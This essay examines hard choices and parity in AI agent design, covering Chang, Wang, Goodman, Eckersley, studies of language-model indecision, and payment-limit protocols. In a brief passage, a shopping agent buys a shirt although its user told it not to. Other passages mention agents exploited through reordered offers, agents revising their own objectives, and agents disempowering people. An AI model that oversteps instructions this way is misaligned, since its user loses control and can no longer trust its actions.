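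The same can happen when choosing a route. A traveller might have no preference between the motorway (60 minutes, scenery 1) and the coast road (95 minutes, scenery 9), and still have none when roadworks end and the coast road takes 90 minutes. No single weight on speed fits both judgments. A weight of 0.5 makes the two roads equal at first, but the traveller should then prefer the coast road as soon as it becomes even a minute faster.

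Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. Preferences that include such pairs violate completeness, one of the five axioms a goal must satisfy for a standard reward to represent it. Chang instead uses the word for things with no common unit of measurement, and argues that the lack of a unit doesn't make a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but it is easy to say which contributes more to a good life.

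Hard choices can also be minor. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper.

### Whether there is a hidden answer

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough. They think one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but the chooser can't tell which. If they are right, an agent should treat a hard choice like any other uncertain one and keep gathering evidence. Wang calls this a minority position and rejects it without argument.

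Chang argues against it. The diner has just tasted both desserts, and the only question is which tastes better to that person now, so it is hard to see what fact the diner could be missing. Chang makes the same argument about a patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, when the question is which the patient finds less painful. In other cases, people may never know for certain that neither option is better, but they rarely need certainty, just as someone walking to work can be sure enough that the kitchen light is off to keep going.

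Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. An epistemicist could cite this as evidence that people misjudge even their own tastes, but it is weak evidence, because it fits the idea that the students had no settled ranking at least as well as the idea that they had one and couldn't see it.

The philosopher John Broome offers another explanation, which is that comparisons can be vague. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, by Laitinen and Sahlgren, illustrates this with his comparison between Stonehenge and a line of churches, arranged from most to least impressive. The churches at one end are more impressive than Stonehenge, and those at the other end are less so. For churches in a zone between them, the answer is indeterminate because "more impressive than" is vague, much as "bald" is. A church in the middle of that zone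 can become slightly more impressive and still be in it, which explains the small improvement test without any new relation between options.

Chang objects that hard choices would be too easy to settle if they were cases of vagueness. When a word has no precise boundary, people may draw one wherever they like, and that settles the matter. Sartre's student could not settle his problem that way. The objection is convincing for the student but less so for someone choosing a dessert, who might happily decide on a whim.

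An agent's designer doesn't need to wait for philosophers to resolve this. Whether the comparison is vague or involves a relation that weights can't express, a score of 0.51 to 0.49 in favour of the motorway is more precise than the traveller's values. Laitinen and Sahlgren make a similar point about robots that rely on very exact calculations. Epistemicism, by contrast, implies that a correct set of weights exists and that an agent might in principle find it.

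### Options on a par

Chang thinks the options in a hard choice are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. People can compare the options and find them similar in value, but neither is better and they are not equal. A small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice, but a large one would.

Chang argues that such options are still comparable, using the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a very bad composer, whom Chang names Talentlessi, even though one carved stone and the other wrote music. If people can compare Michelangelo with one composer, they can compare him with others, including Mozart, even when the result is not a ranking.

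In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that when someone lacks information, the options can't be compared at all, or a word is vague, nothing about the options themselves rules out tossing a coin. When the options are on a par, Chang argues, the relation between them never permits a coin toss. Only an outside consideration, such as saving time, could justify one. Wang disagrees and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona. The disagreement may make little difference in practice, since few travellers want to deliberate for long about a weekend away, and saving time could justify a toss even on Chang's view.

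Chang argues that people should commit instead. Someone torn between philosophy and law who commits to philosophy creates a new reason to pursue it. People can also "drift", as when someone intentionally stays in a relationship without committing to it. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports Chang's argument that a machine's prediction of how someone would commit is no substitute for the commitment. If the person never commits, their values don't change, and the machine's values diverge from theirs.

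Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, faults three assumptions in the design of AI systems: that values behave like quantities, that one of two options must be better unless they are equal, and that values already exist for a machine to find. Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for a person to decide.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, Chang responded to the objection that this affects only a few hard decisions and an agent could handle all the easy ones correctly. She compared such an agent to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices is bad, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted. The analogy works well for careers and less well for the choice between two roads, although an agent that makes hundreds of small choices a year for someone could also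 shape how they live.

Recognising parity would be difficult for a machine. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that parity is not transitive. The sorbet is on a par with both the plain pie and the pie with cream, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. A company ranking 100 job candidates in the usual way needs one score for each, but to record which candidates are on a par, it may have to judge each of the 4,950 pairs.

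Chang is working on such a system with a small team. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified models. In recruitment, the software would apply an employer's criteria, flag candidates who are on a par, and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most. The committee's answer would also shape how the software handles later cases. The team is also making a prototype app to help people think through personal choices.

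### Fairness as a hard choice

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses Chang's theory to argue that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces everything that matters to one number. A number can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another, so numbers cannot represent parity.

His main example is an employer who wants an algorithm to recommend job candidates fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and many of them conflict. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and 50 people in the first group and 25 in the second are suited to the job. An algorithm that recommends exactly those 75 people gives suitable candidates in both groups the same chance, which meets a standard called equal opportunity. But it recommends half of the first group and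 a quarter of the second, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal rates. (This "parity" has nothing to do with Chang's.)

The algorithm could equalise the rates by also recommending 25 unsuited people from the second group. Then a third of that group's unsuited candidates would be recommended, compared with none of the first group's, which violates another fairness standard, equalised odds. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that leaving this choice to AI would be "unconscionable".

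The arithmetic shows that the employer must give something up, but it doesn't show that the definitions are on a par. A hospital hiring surgeons might think that recommending unsuited people is plainly worse than unequal rates. To establish parity, Goodman would need something like the small improvement test, showing that the employer remains torn even after satisfying one definition requires giving up slightly less.

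### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang agrees with Chang and Goodman that current agents fail to recognise hard choices, which he calls the Identification Problem. He argues that the fault lies in the agents' design, because an agent built as an optimiser looks for the best option even in a hard choice, where there isn't one.

A weighted sum always ranks one option above another or ties them, so using one assumes completeness. Pareto filtering doesn't help, because an option that survives the filter may still be easy to reject, like the nine-hour mountain track.

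Pareto filtering can't distinguish hard choices from ties either. Suppose a shopper can have three apples and four oranges, or one apple and seven oranges. Each basket has more of one fruit, so both are Pareto-optimal. One shopper might be exactly indifferent between them, so adding half an orange to one basket would make her prefer it. Another might still have no preference after that addition. The filter keeps both original baskets for either shopper.

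High entropy isn't enough to identify a hard choice. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the possible actions. With two actions, it is higher when the agent gives each a 50% chance than when it gives them 10% and 90%. But an even split can also mean that the agent lacks information or that the options are equally good.

Wang argues that failing to recognize hard choices leads to three kinds of misalignment. The first, which he calls the blockage problem, arises even if every expert agrees about ethics. Suppose the experts are all certain that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no exact weighting of the two is correct. An agent that weights the two equally is then misaligned with the experts, even though they have no disagreement or doubt. A few moral theories avoid this problem, such as a pure utilitarianism that adds everything up, but most developers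 want their systems to respect several values.

The untrustworthiness problem is that people might not trust such an agent. If Sartre's student had decided without difficulty, people would think something was wrong with him and might hesitate to let him make serious decisions for them. This is the weakest of the three arguments. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without asking whether it could recognise a hard choice.

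The unreliability problem affects agents that learn from past choices. A person who books Lisbon might prefer it, might have picked it arbitrarily, or might have been torn at first and then formed a preference by thinking it over. The booking looks the same in all three cases. In Goodman's example, an agent sees Alice choose apple pie over lemon sorbet and infers that she likes the pie at least as much. It then predicts that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet whenever she can. If the desserts are on a par for her, she may well choose the sorbet next time.

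*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) supports this part of Wang's case with a mathematical model and simulations. It distinguishes conflict, where a person has strong priorities on both sides, from indifference, where they have none on either. Deciding whether a runaway trolley hits their mother or 1,000 strangers is an example of conflict, and deciding between an old sandwich and a plastic bag is an example of indifference. A survey that forces an answer records only the choice in both cases.

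In the simulations, some people resolved their indecision at random, or always by the same priority. The learning program assumed they were answering in the usual way, and its accuracy fell sharply on some measures. The program needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision, even if a single answer covered both conflict and indifference. Wang doubts that ordinary survey respondents could tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, but on this evidence an agent could benefit from their answers even if they can't.

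### Wang's criticisms of Chang and Goodman

Wang objects that Chang doesn't say which kind of AI the argument is about. Goodman is more specific, but he discusses only supervised and reinforcement learning, and he wrote before ChatGPT. Neither considers that an advanced language model can call a choice hard and explain why. Wang also says that neither makes a constructive proposal or explains why machines need to recognise hard choices, given that older software never did.

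Wang's more philosophical objection is that Chang defines a hard choice as one in which a person's reasons run out, but AI systems don't respond to reasons at all. A self-driving car might always choose to arrive later rather than risk a pedestrian's life. In Wang's view, the car ranks the options correctly without understanding why the pedestrian matters, so a theory about reasons explains little about what the car is doing.

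The criticism that Chang's proposal is vague about technology is fair, but the others are less damaging. The proposal is constructive, though an early one, and the analogy with controlling parents is meant to explain why hard choices matter. The proposal also doesn't obviously require a machine that responds to reasons, because it may be enough for the machine to detect when its user's reasons no longer settle the choice.

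### An ensemble of permissible weights

Wang's proposal draws on a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare a torn person to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang suggests building an agent the same way, as an ensemble of scoring models with slightly different weights. The agent has a preference only if all the models agree.

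Suppose that any weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible for a traveller, and the agent has five models in that range. The table shows their scores for the motorway and the coast road, before and after the coast road becomes five minutes faster:

| Weight on speed | Motorway | Coast road (95 min) | Choice | Coast road (90 min) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Coast | 0.66 | Coast |
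| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Coast | 0.61 | Coast |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie | 0.57 | Coast |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Motorway | 0.53 | Motorway |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Motorway | 0.49 | Motorway |

The models split at first and still split after the improvement, so the ensemble passes the small improvement test. They would all choose the coast road if it took 83 minutes, which fits Chang's idea that a large enough improvement settles the choice. For a commuter whose permissible weights run from 0.7 to 0.9, every model picks the motorway, so choosing between the same two roads is not a hard choice.

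The scale has to stay fixed at 60 to 95 minutes, because rescaling after the improvement would give the coast road 0 for speed again.

The ensemble also makes it unnecessary to label thousands of pairs. A company ranking 100 candidates with five models would need 500 scores, and could use them to find the pairs that the models rank differently.

Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and hasn't tested it, and the route example shows some of its difficulties. Someone has to decide which weights are permissible, and the result depends heavily on that decision. With a range of 0.51 to 0.6, every model would rank the motorway above the original coast road, while with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the agent would treat almost every choice as hard. The boundary is also suspiciously sharp, since shortening the coast road from 84 minutes to 83 changes it from a hard choice to clearly better than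 the motorway.

An ensemble of weighted sums also has the same faults as a single weighted sum. None of its models would ever pick the valley road, even though a traveller torn between aims might welcome it as a compromise.

The split among the models alone also doesn't show whether a choice is hard or the agent is just unsure. The five models would split in the same way if the traveller had one settled weight and each model were a guess at it. Wang acknowledges that engineers already use ranges of weights to handle uncertainty, in a method called robust optimisation, but notes that the method assumes a correct set of weights exists. The difference matters when the agent asks the traveller a question, because an unsure agent is asking for information the traveller already has, while an agent facing a hard choice is asking the traveller to make up their mind.

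### Exploiting an agent with no preference

A standard argument for complete preferences is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose the ensemble agent has booked a seat on a coach that takes the coast road in 90 minutes. A booking site offers to swap it for a seat on the motorway coach. The models disagree about which is better, so the agent has no objection and accepts. The site then offers a seat on another coach, which takes the coast road in 95 minutes. The models disagree again, and the agent accepts. It now has a seat that all its models rank below its original one.

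This resembles the trick that Lichtenstein and Slovic used to show students how they could lose money. But the students had circular preferences, while the agent's preferences are only incomplete, which is harmless unless the agent treats that as permission to accept anything.

A simple safeguard is for the agent to accept a swap only when every model ranks the new option higher. The agent would then keep its first seat. But its choices would depend on which option it saw first, so a booking site could influence it by reordering its offers. Another safeguard is for the agent to remember what it has given up and refuse anything that every model ranks below an option it gave up earlier. It could then take the motorway coach but would reject the slower coastal one. This works only if the agent keeps a record of earlier offers, including those from previous sessions.

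The danger of exploitation is a reason to design the agent's rule for swaps carefully, but it doesn't show that the traveller secretly prefers one road. An agent that invented a preference to protect itself couldn't be exploited this way, but it could misrepresent its user.

### Language models that call a choice hard

Wang claims that AI agents can't identify hard choices, even though language models can write at length about how difficult a choice is. He argues that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona uses text prediction to play the role of someone weighing sunshine against money, but doesn't weigh them itself. He allows that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but thinks the training data would be hard to collect, because records of choices rarely show the difference between incommensurability, equality and uncertainty.

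The point about role-play is less persuasive for an agent that can spend money. If an agent books the flight to Lisbon, the booking is real, whatever was happening inside the model. And a user who just wants to know when to step in mostly needs the labels to be accurate, even if the model didn't experience any difficulty.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models choose between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and the options were to choose either patient or flip a coin. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped the coin much less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it more than the other models, but its rate was still well below the human one. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information"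 made little difference for most of the models.

The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. The models became more willing to express indecision, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. All of these models are now old. A coin flip also doesn't show why someone is undecided. They might be torn, think the patients equally deserving, or not want to be responsible for the result.

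Newer models can also be too decisive. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared people and leading models on ten conflicts between values, such as honesty against equity. Depending on the conflict, 52% to 74% of people took the majority side. Where the models favored the same side, they chose it in 87% to 99% of their answers. A close vote doesn't prove that anyone found the choice hard, since each person might have been sure of their answer. But the study left out answers that changed when the options appeared in a different order, treating those people as nearly indifferent between the two values, when some of them may have been torn.

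Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a settled choice as open. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models received a list of someone's preferences and had to work out whether it settled a further comparison. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and called two items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences linked them. An agent that did this with a user's stated priorities would ask them to decide something they had already decided.

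Together, these studies support a narrower claim than Wang's. Language models can describe a choice as hard, but there is little evidence that they do so in the right cases.

### Objectives that can't satisfy every principle

Hard choices about holidays arise from one person's values. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from theorems about what makes one population better off than another. He argues that systems that make serious decisions about many people's lives, such as those that allocate medical resources, should not have an objective that ranks every outcome.

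One of the theorems he discusses, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four appealing principles can't all hold in a complete ranking. The numbers below, which stand for how well each person's life goes, are only for illustration:

1. Start with a million people at 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a very large number of people whose lives are just worth living, at 1. Everyone who already existed has gained and the new lives are good ones, so the result is no worse.
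2. Replace this unequal population with an equal one of the same size, in which everyone is at 2. If there are enough people at the bottom, greater equality makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the original million people at 100. According to the last principle, some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If the original million are such a population, they are at least as good as the crowd at 3.

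The first three steps imply that the crowd at 3 is better than the original million, but the fourth implies that it isn't, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four. Learning the objective from people doesn't solve the problem, because supervisors who find each principle convincing will give answers that contain the same contradiction.

One response is to give up a principle. Some philosophers, for instance, accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a controversial answer into a powerful system. He proposes making the objective uncertain instead, and considers two ways to do this.

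An objective can leave some comparisons undecided, as Wang's ensemble does. Eckersley proves that at least two of the steps must then be undecided. If the system accepted the first three without reservation, they would imply that the crowd at 3 is better, so the fourth would be false rather than undecided.

Alternatively, the system can assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one is 25% or more. In general, for a circle of n steps, at least one principle has a 1/n or greater chance of being violated. This method gives the agent more guidance, because the agent can act when one option is much more likely to be best and ask a person when the probabilities are close.

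The second method is compatible with one correct ranking that nobody knows, so it fits epistemicism and incommensurability equally well. The theorems also don't show that ordinary choices are hard, because a choice between two roads or two hotels doesn't force the traveller's principles into a circle. In reply to a related objection, Eckersley argues that small decisions by bureaucracies and their software can already violate principles that people want them to respect. That is plausible for medical budgets but hard to apply to a shopping agent.

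Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less likely to try to disempower people, because an agent that isn't sure what is best has more reason to tolerate others.

### Resolving a hard choice

Even an agent that recognises hard choices perfectly would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. He defines resolving a hard choice as going from no preference to a preference through deliberation that changes what the chooser cares about. If Sartre's student thinks hard and decides to fight, he has partly changed who he is. Tossing a coin would also pick an option, but it would leave his values unchanged.

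An agent can easily pick an option, either at random or by dropping all but one of the models in its ensemble. But Wang argues that no known technology lets an agent revise its own objectives as people revise theirs. Some systems can adjust their rewards, but only under higher-level rules that people designed to serve human purposes. A language model can reason in writing and reach a firm recommendation, though this doesn't show that its objectives changed.

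Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that anyone else could resolve a robot's hard choices in advance. People can create reasons through promises and commitments because they have the authority to bind themselves. Robots lack that authority. Suppose designers program a delivery robot always to choose route P over route R when the two are on a par. The robot then no longer treats that choice as hard, but it may face a new hard choice between P and a slightly improved R. The designers may also lack the authority to commit on the user's behalf. The robot could phone its user whenever it got stuck, but then it would be less autonomous.

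Wang is undecided about whether anyone should build agents that can resolve hard choices themselves. Such an agent would have to be able to change its own objectives, which could lead it away from what people want and make its behaviour harder to explain. Perhaps people should also make some trade-offs themselves, even if an agent could make them well. But a self-driving car can't stop to consult its passenger at every difficult moment, and picking at random is not always appropriate.

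Wang adds a more speculative reason in favour. Choosing at random breaks the link between an agent's internal state and its action, which makes it harder to hold the agent accountable. If people want to hold AI agents morally or legally responsible for hard choices, the agents would have to resolve those choices themselves. Wang admits this is "a big 'if'", since most philosophers doubt that AI agents can bear such responsibility.

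Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest the more modest possibility of treating every option in a hard choice as good enough and letting the robot flip a coin. This would suit a traveller torn between the motorway and the coast road, who has little to complain about either way, but not the kidney patients, one of whom goes without a kidney. The robot would still have to identify the choice as hard first, because a traveller with a job interview in an hour is not torn between the two roads.

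## Arguments over which trade-offs people should decide themselves

A traveller torn between two roads might happily let an agent toss a coin, but probably wouldn't let it choose a career that way. Some technologists want a simple rule that machines may advise people but never decide for them. Chang wants people in the loop but rejects this rule because no government or organisation could enforce it worldwide, and because machines already make decisions for people. Social media algorithms decide what news people read, and banks' algorithms have for years determined who qualifies for a mortgage. People therefore still have to work out which trade-offs they should decide themselves.

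### Authority and the worth of choosing

One argument is that people are entitled to decide trade-offs within their own lives, even if they decide badly. For example, if a traveller wants to take the motorway, an agent that takes the coast road instead has overridden them, even if they would have regretted the motorway and end up enjoying the view.

The natural reply is that people who have authority over a decision can also hand it over. They let friends order dinner for them and give relatives power of attorney. The decision remains theirs as long as they know what they have handed over and can take it back. The AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, reflects this idea. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user authorises in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way.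 The reply is weaker when users don't know that a trade-off exists. Someone who says "book me a room" hasn't knowingly handed over the choice between a frugal model and one that spends $146 more a night.

Another argument is that people gain something by choosing for themselves. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) considers a hard choice between careers in music and accountancy. Kozlovski argues that people making ordinary decisions look for the best answer, as detectives do, but that hard choices have no best answer, so people making them are more like authors writing the next line of their lives. On this view, delegating a hard choice can't improve it, and the person gives up a chance to decide who they will be. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the philosopher Linda Eggert similarly asks whether people lose anything of moral significance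 by delegating certain decisions to AI, apart from any harmful consequences.

Defenders of delegation can accept this about careers but deny that it applies to much else. Someone who lets an agent order the packaging and spends the evening practising the violin has also decided what kind of life to lead. People also commit to things they never chose, such as the town they grew up in, so they could perhaps commit to an agent's choice later. But the agent would still have decided which life they could commit to, which is a serious loss when the choice is between two careers and a very small one when it is between two roads.

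### Accountability, legitimacy and skill

When a person makes a decision, it is usually clear who must answer for it. Fortune describes how an agent can make this unclear. A user asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

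Better records could answer part of this objection. According to Fortune, five things would have to be in place:

- proof that ties the user's account, the agent and the task together
- limits specific to that task
- a verifiable link between the records of each company involved
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later tampering

The Senate bill would generally require agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. Even with a complete chain, nobody would have to explain why the agent chose a flimsy shirt at $12 over a sturdy one at $28.

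Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes good if nobody is responsible for what a machine decides. The idea has some appeal when two patients need the same kidney, because a machine could spare a doctor the burden of choosing who goes without. But that patient's family may still want to know why. In commerce, a gap in responsibility would mostly benefit the company that sold the agent. Danaher's argument is most persuasive when people have openly adopted a rule and will answer for it, so that no one has to take the blame for each outcome.

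Choices often harm people other than those who make them. If an AI purchasing agent picks a cheap supplier that dumps its waste in a river, the purchase harms people downstream whom neither the agent nor the purchasing manager has consulted. Requiring the manager's approval would not solve this, because the manager has no more right to pollute the river than the agent has. The people downstream need a rule from a body that answers to them, such as a legislature or a regulator, and a machine may apply that rule as faithfully as a clerk would. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports human control of the rule, but not necessarily of each purchase.

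People may also get worse at making trade-offs if they stop making them. A manager who has inspected packaging for years might realise that a low rejection rate means the warehouse has stopped checking, while a successor who has only seen the agent's choices might miss this. How much this matters depends on how fast such judgement fades and whether anyone will need it again. Many drivers can no longer read a paper map and don't miss the skill, but the loss matters more for a manager who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes.

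Practice could help. For example, the manager could choose the supplier for one order in twenty before seeing the agent's choice. Those choices would also give the agent new evidence of what the manager wants, which it can't get from a record of its own decisions.

### The case for delegation

Some decisions come too fast for people to make. Wang points out that a self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey. Handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be very dangerous. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading and of some uses of AI in healthcare and war.

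Other decisions leave enough time for a person to make them, but there are too many. Suppose a company places 3,000 packaging orders a year, and a manager needs ten minutes per order to compare price, quality and emissions properly. That comes to 500 hours, more than a quarter of a working year. The manager would probably start to skim, and the company would be paying for the manager's time without getting proper comparisons.

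Consistency also favours delegation, at least in principle. A fixed formula treats identical cases identically, whereas participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study sometimes changed their answers when a comparison was repeated. Agents built on language models may not have this advantage, since many change their choice when the options are reordered. A consistent agent also repeats its mistakes. If it gives quality the wrong weight, it spoils all 3,000 orders, not just the one that a manager might misjudge on a busy afternoon.

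Another argument for letting agents decide is that it spares people trivial choices. Few people would feel freer for having to compare forty brands of printer paper. Making them do it would also override the authority that arguments for human decision are meant to protect, because a person may reasonably decide that a trade-off isn't worth their time. They can decide this only when the loss or risk is theirs to accept. A traveller can give up 35 minutes of their own holiday but cannot accept a risk on behalf of a cyclist.

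### A game in which people chose their partner

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether people simply prefer the agent that performs best. They used a game in which a person and an AI agent caught moving targets for a shared score. One agent, called Ignorant, went after points as if it were playing alone. Four others followed the same kind of plan with an extra rule to make them better partners, such as keeping to a different area or going for targets the person was unlikely to chase. Participants played a round with each of two agents and said which they preferred, then did this again with a different number of targets on the screen.

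Ignorant caught more than any other agent, but the people who played with it caught less. Participants chose it in 20% of its pairings when there were at most five targets on the screen, and in 23% when there were up to 15. The most popular agent in each version was chosen in 67% or 68% of its pairings.

This preference did little harm to the teams' scores. With few targets, teams with Ignorant had the highest combined score, but teams with a more considerate agent called Omit scored nearly as high. With many targets, the Omit teams scored slightly higher, though the difference could have been due to chance.

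Mayer and colleagues found that neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect on people's choices. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, though they minded a gap less when they were ahead. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets the person was already chasing. The researchers conclude that people want a partner that lets them contribute meaningfully.

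The game offers only limited support for leaving trade-offs to people. Everyone had the same aim, the highest team score, so nobody had to weigh one aim against another. Participants also wanted a share of the catching, which is the enjoyable part of the game, whereas people often use a booking agent to avoid work. A traveller may want to choose between the coast and the motorway but not to fill in the car hire form. Some participants may also have rejected Ignorant because it kept getting in their way, which is a complaint about how it behaved more than about who had control. The results give designers reason not to assume that users will choose the agent with the best score. They don't show who ought to decide, because people can misjudge which decisions to delegate and which to keep.

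### Six ways to divide the decision

The choice is rarely between a person who decides everything and an agent that does. The arrangements in use or under discussion differ in who sets the trade-off and when. To compare them, suppose the purchasing agent has three packaging suppliers:

| Supplier | Price per box | Boxes rejected | Emissions per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.50 | 4% | 600 g |
| B | $0.55 | 2% | 400 g |
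| C | $0.62 | 1% | 450 g |

All three are Pareto-optimal, because A is cheapest, B has the lowest emissions and C has the fewest rejects. The next table applies each arrangement to this order and to the holiday route.

| Arrangement | Who sets the trade-off, and when | Holiday route | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | The agent, but a person can refuse the result | The agent proposes the motorway and the traveller says yes or no | The manager signs off an order from A |
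| Short menu of Pareto-optimal options | A person, at the time of the choice | The traveller picks one of the three roads | The manager picks A, B or C |
| Standing instruction with limits | A person, in advance, except for whatever the limits leave open | "At most 85 minutes, then the most scenic" gives the valley road | "At most 3% rejected, then the cheapest" gives B |
| Supervision with power to stop | The agent, unless a person steps in | The traveller can overrule the agent before the motorway junction | The manager can cancel an order before it ships |
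| Random choice between hard options | Nobody, though someone decides which options enter the draw | A coin decides between the motorway and the coast road | A coin decides between B and C |
| Full delegation | The agent, using default weights or ones it has learned | The traveller finds out on the way | The manager sees the invoice |

Under the approval arrangement, a manager who sees only an order from A can't tell that paying another five cents a box would halve the rejects and cut emissions by a third. A menu shows the manager that trade-off but takes more of their time.

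The options on a menu depend on whoever draws it up. Software that finds its options by varying the weights in a weighted sum will never offer the valley road. With two hundred suppliers, it would also have to omit most of the Pareto-optimal ones, and choosing which to omit is itself a trade-off.

A standing instruction takes the least attention per decision, but people have to write it before they know the options. If the manager had allowed 5% rejects, the agent would have chosen A. Limits also exclude options that narrowly miss them, though people can tell the agent to ask about such an option when it is much better on everything else.

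Supervision works only if the person notices the decision in time to undo it, and how well people do that is an empirical question. Random choice suits the torn traveller. If the company tossed a coin before every order, it would eventually split its business about equally between B and C and pay an average of about 58.5 cents a box. That may be a sensible policy, since it keeps two suppliers in business, but the manager could adopt it deliberately instead. Under full delegation, the agent's developer may have set the trade-off before the user first opened the agent.

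### Payment limits that users sign in advance

Standing instructions are becoming part of the payment system. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that develops authentication standards. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes a shift from payments that a user triggers to continuous processes that follow a policy. The Agent Payments Protocol lets users sign such policies, and the alliance's working groups are still developing it.

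AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, for version 0.2, lists the limits that merchants and payment companies can check. A user can restrict:

- the merchants the agent may buy from and the exact items it may choose among
- the amount of a payment and the total budget for repeated ones
- how often the agent may pay, for example monthly and at most 12 times
- the payment method and the date of payment

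None of these limits directly covers quality, comfort or emissions. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The software can reject a payment of $1,001, but none of the standard limits covers the view from the seats. It would accept back-row tickets for $990 unless the user had listed the acceptable tickets one by one.

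The protocol offers some ways round this. Before the user leaves, the agent must repeat back its interpretation of the request, and the user must approve it. If the request doesn't name a specific product, a merchant that is unsure it can meet the user's needs can bring the user back to confirm the purchase, so the user approves a single decision instead of relying on a standing instruction. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also lets designers define new types of limit, but they must supply an exact procedure for testing each one. A limit such as "at most 400 g of emissions per box" could meet that requirement if the merchant supplied the figure, while "close to the main stage" would need to be defined by a list of seats or a distance in metres.

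A company can also use the existing limits indirectly. If its staff vet the suppliers' factories and put only acceptable suppliers on the list of merchants, the agent can't save money by choosing one that falls below the minimum standard. The staff have then decided part of the trade-off, and the agent decides the rest when it chooses among the listed suppliers.

A limit is useful only if it reaches the company that has to enforce it. In the shirt example, the user might have given the agent general permission weeks earlier to use the retailer's site. The retailer would see a valid permission, but only the AI company would have the instruction not to buy. Fortune describes a remedy in which the AI company turns the request into limits that other systems can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, and the user approves them before the agent starts.

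Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely exchange now. That should make disputes easier to settle.

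### Livers and the people who set the rules

Allocating donated livers involves a much harder trade-off, which no single user could settle. Wang explains that Bertsimas and colleagues plotted their simulation results as curves to show how much of one aim people would have to give up to get more of another. Suppose one step towards wider sharing saved 20 lives a year and added 50 miles to the average journey, while the next step added another 50 miles and saved only two more. A committee could see where wider sharing stops saving many more lives, but it would still have to decide whether two lives a year justify the extra distance, cost and risk to the organs.

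The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, faces this decision. Its committees have been working on continuous distribution, which replaces fixed geographical boundaries with a points score. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* describes a version for livers in which the score is a weighted sum of medical priority, the patient's biology, access to transplants and efficiency.

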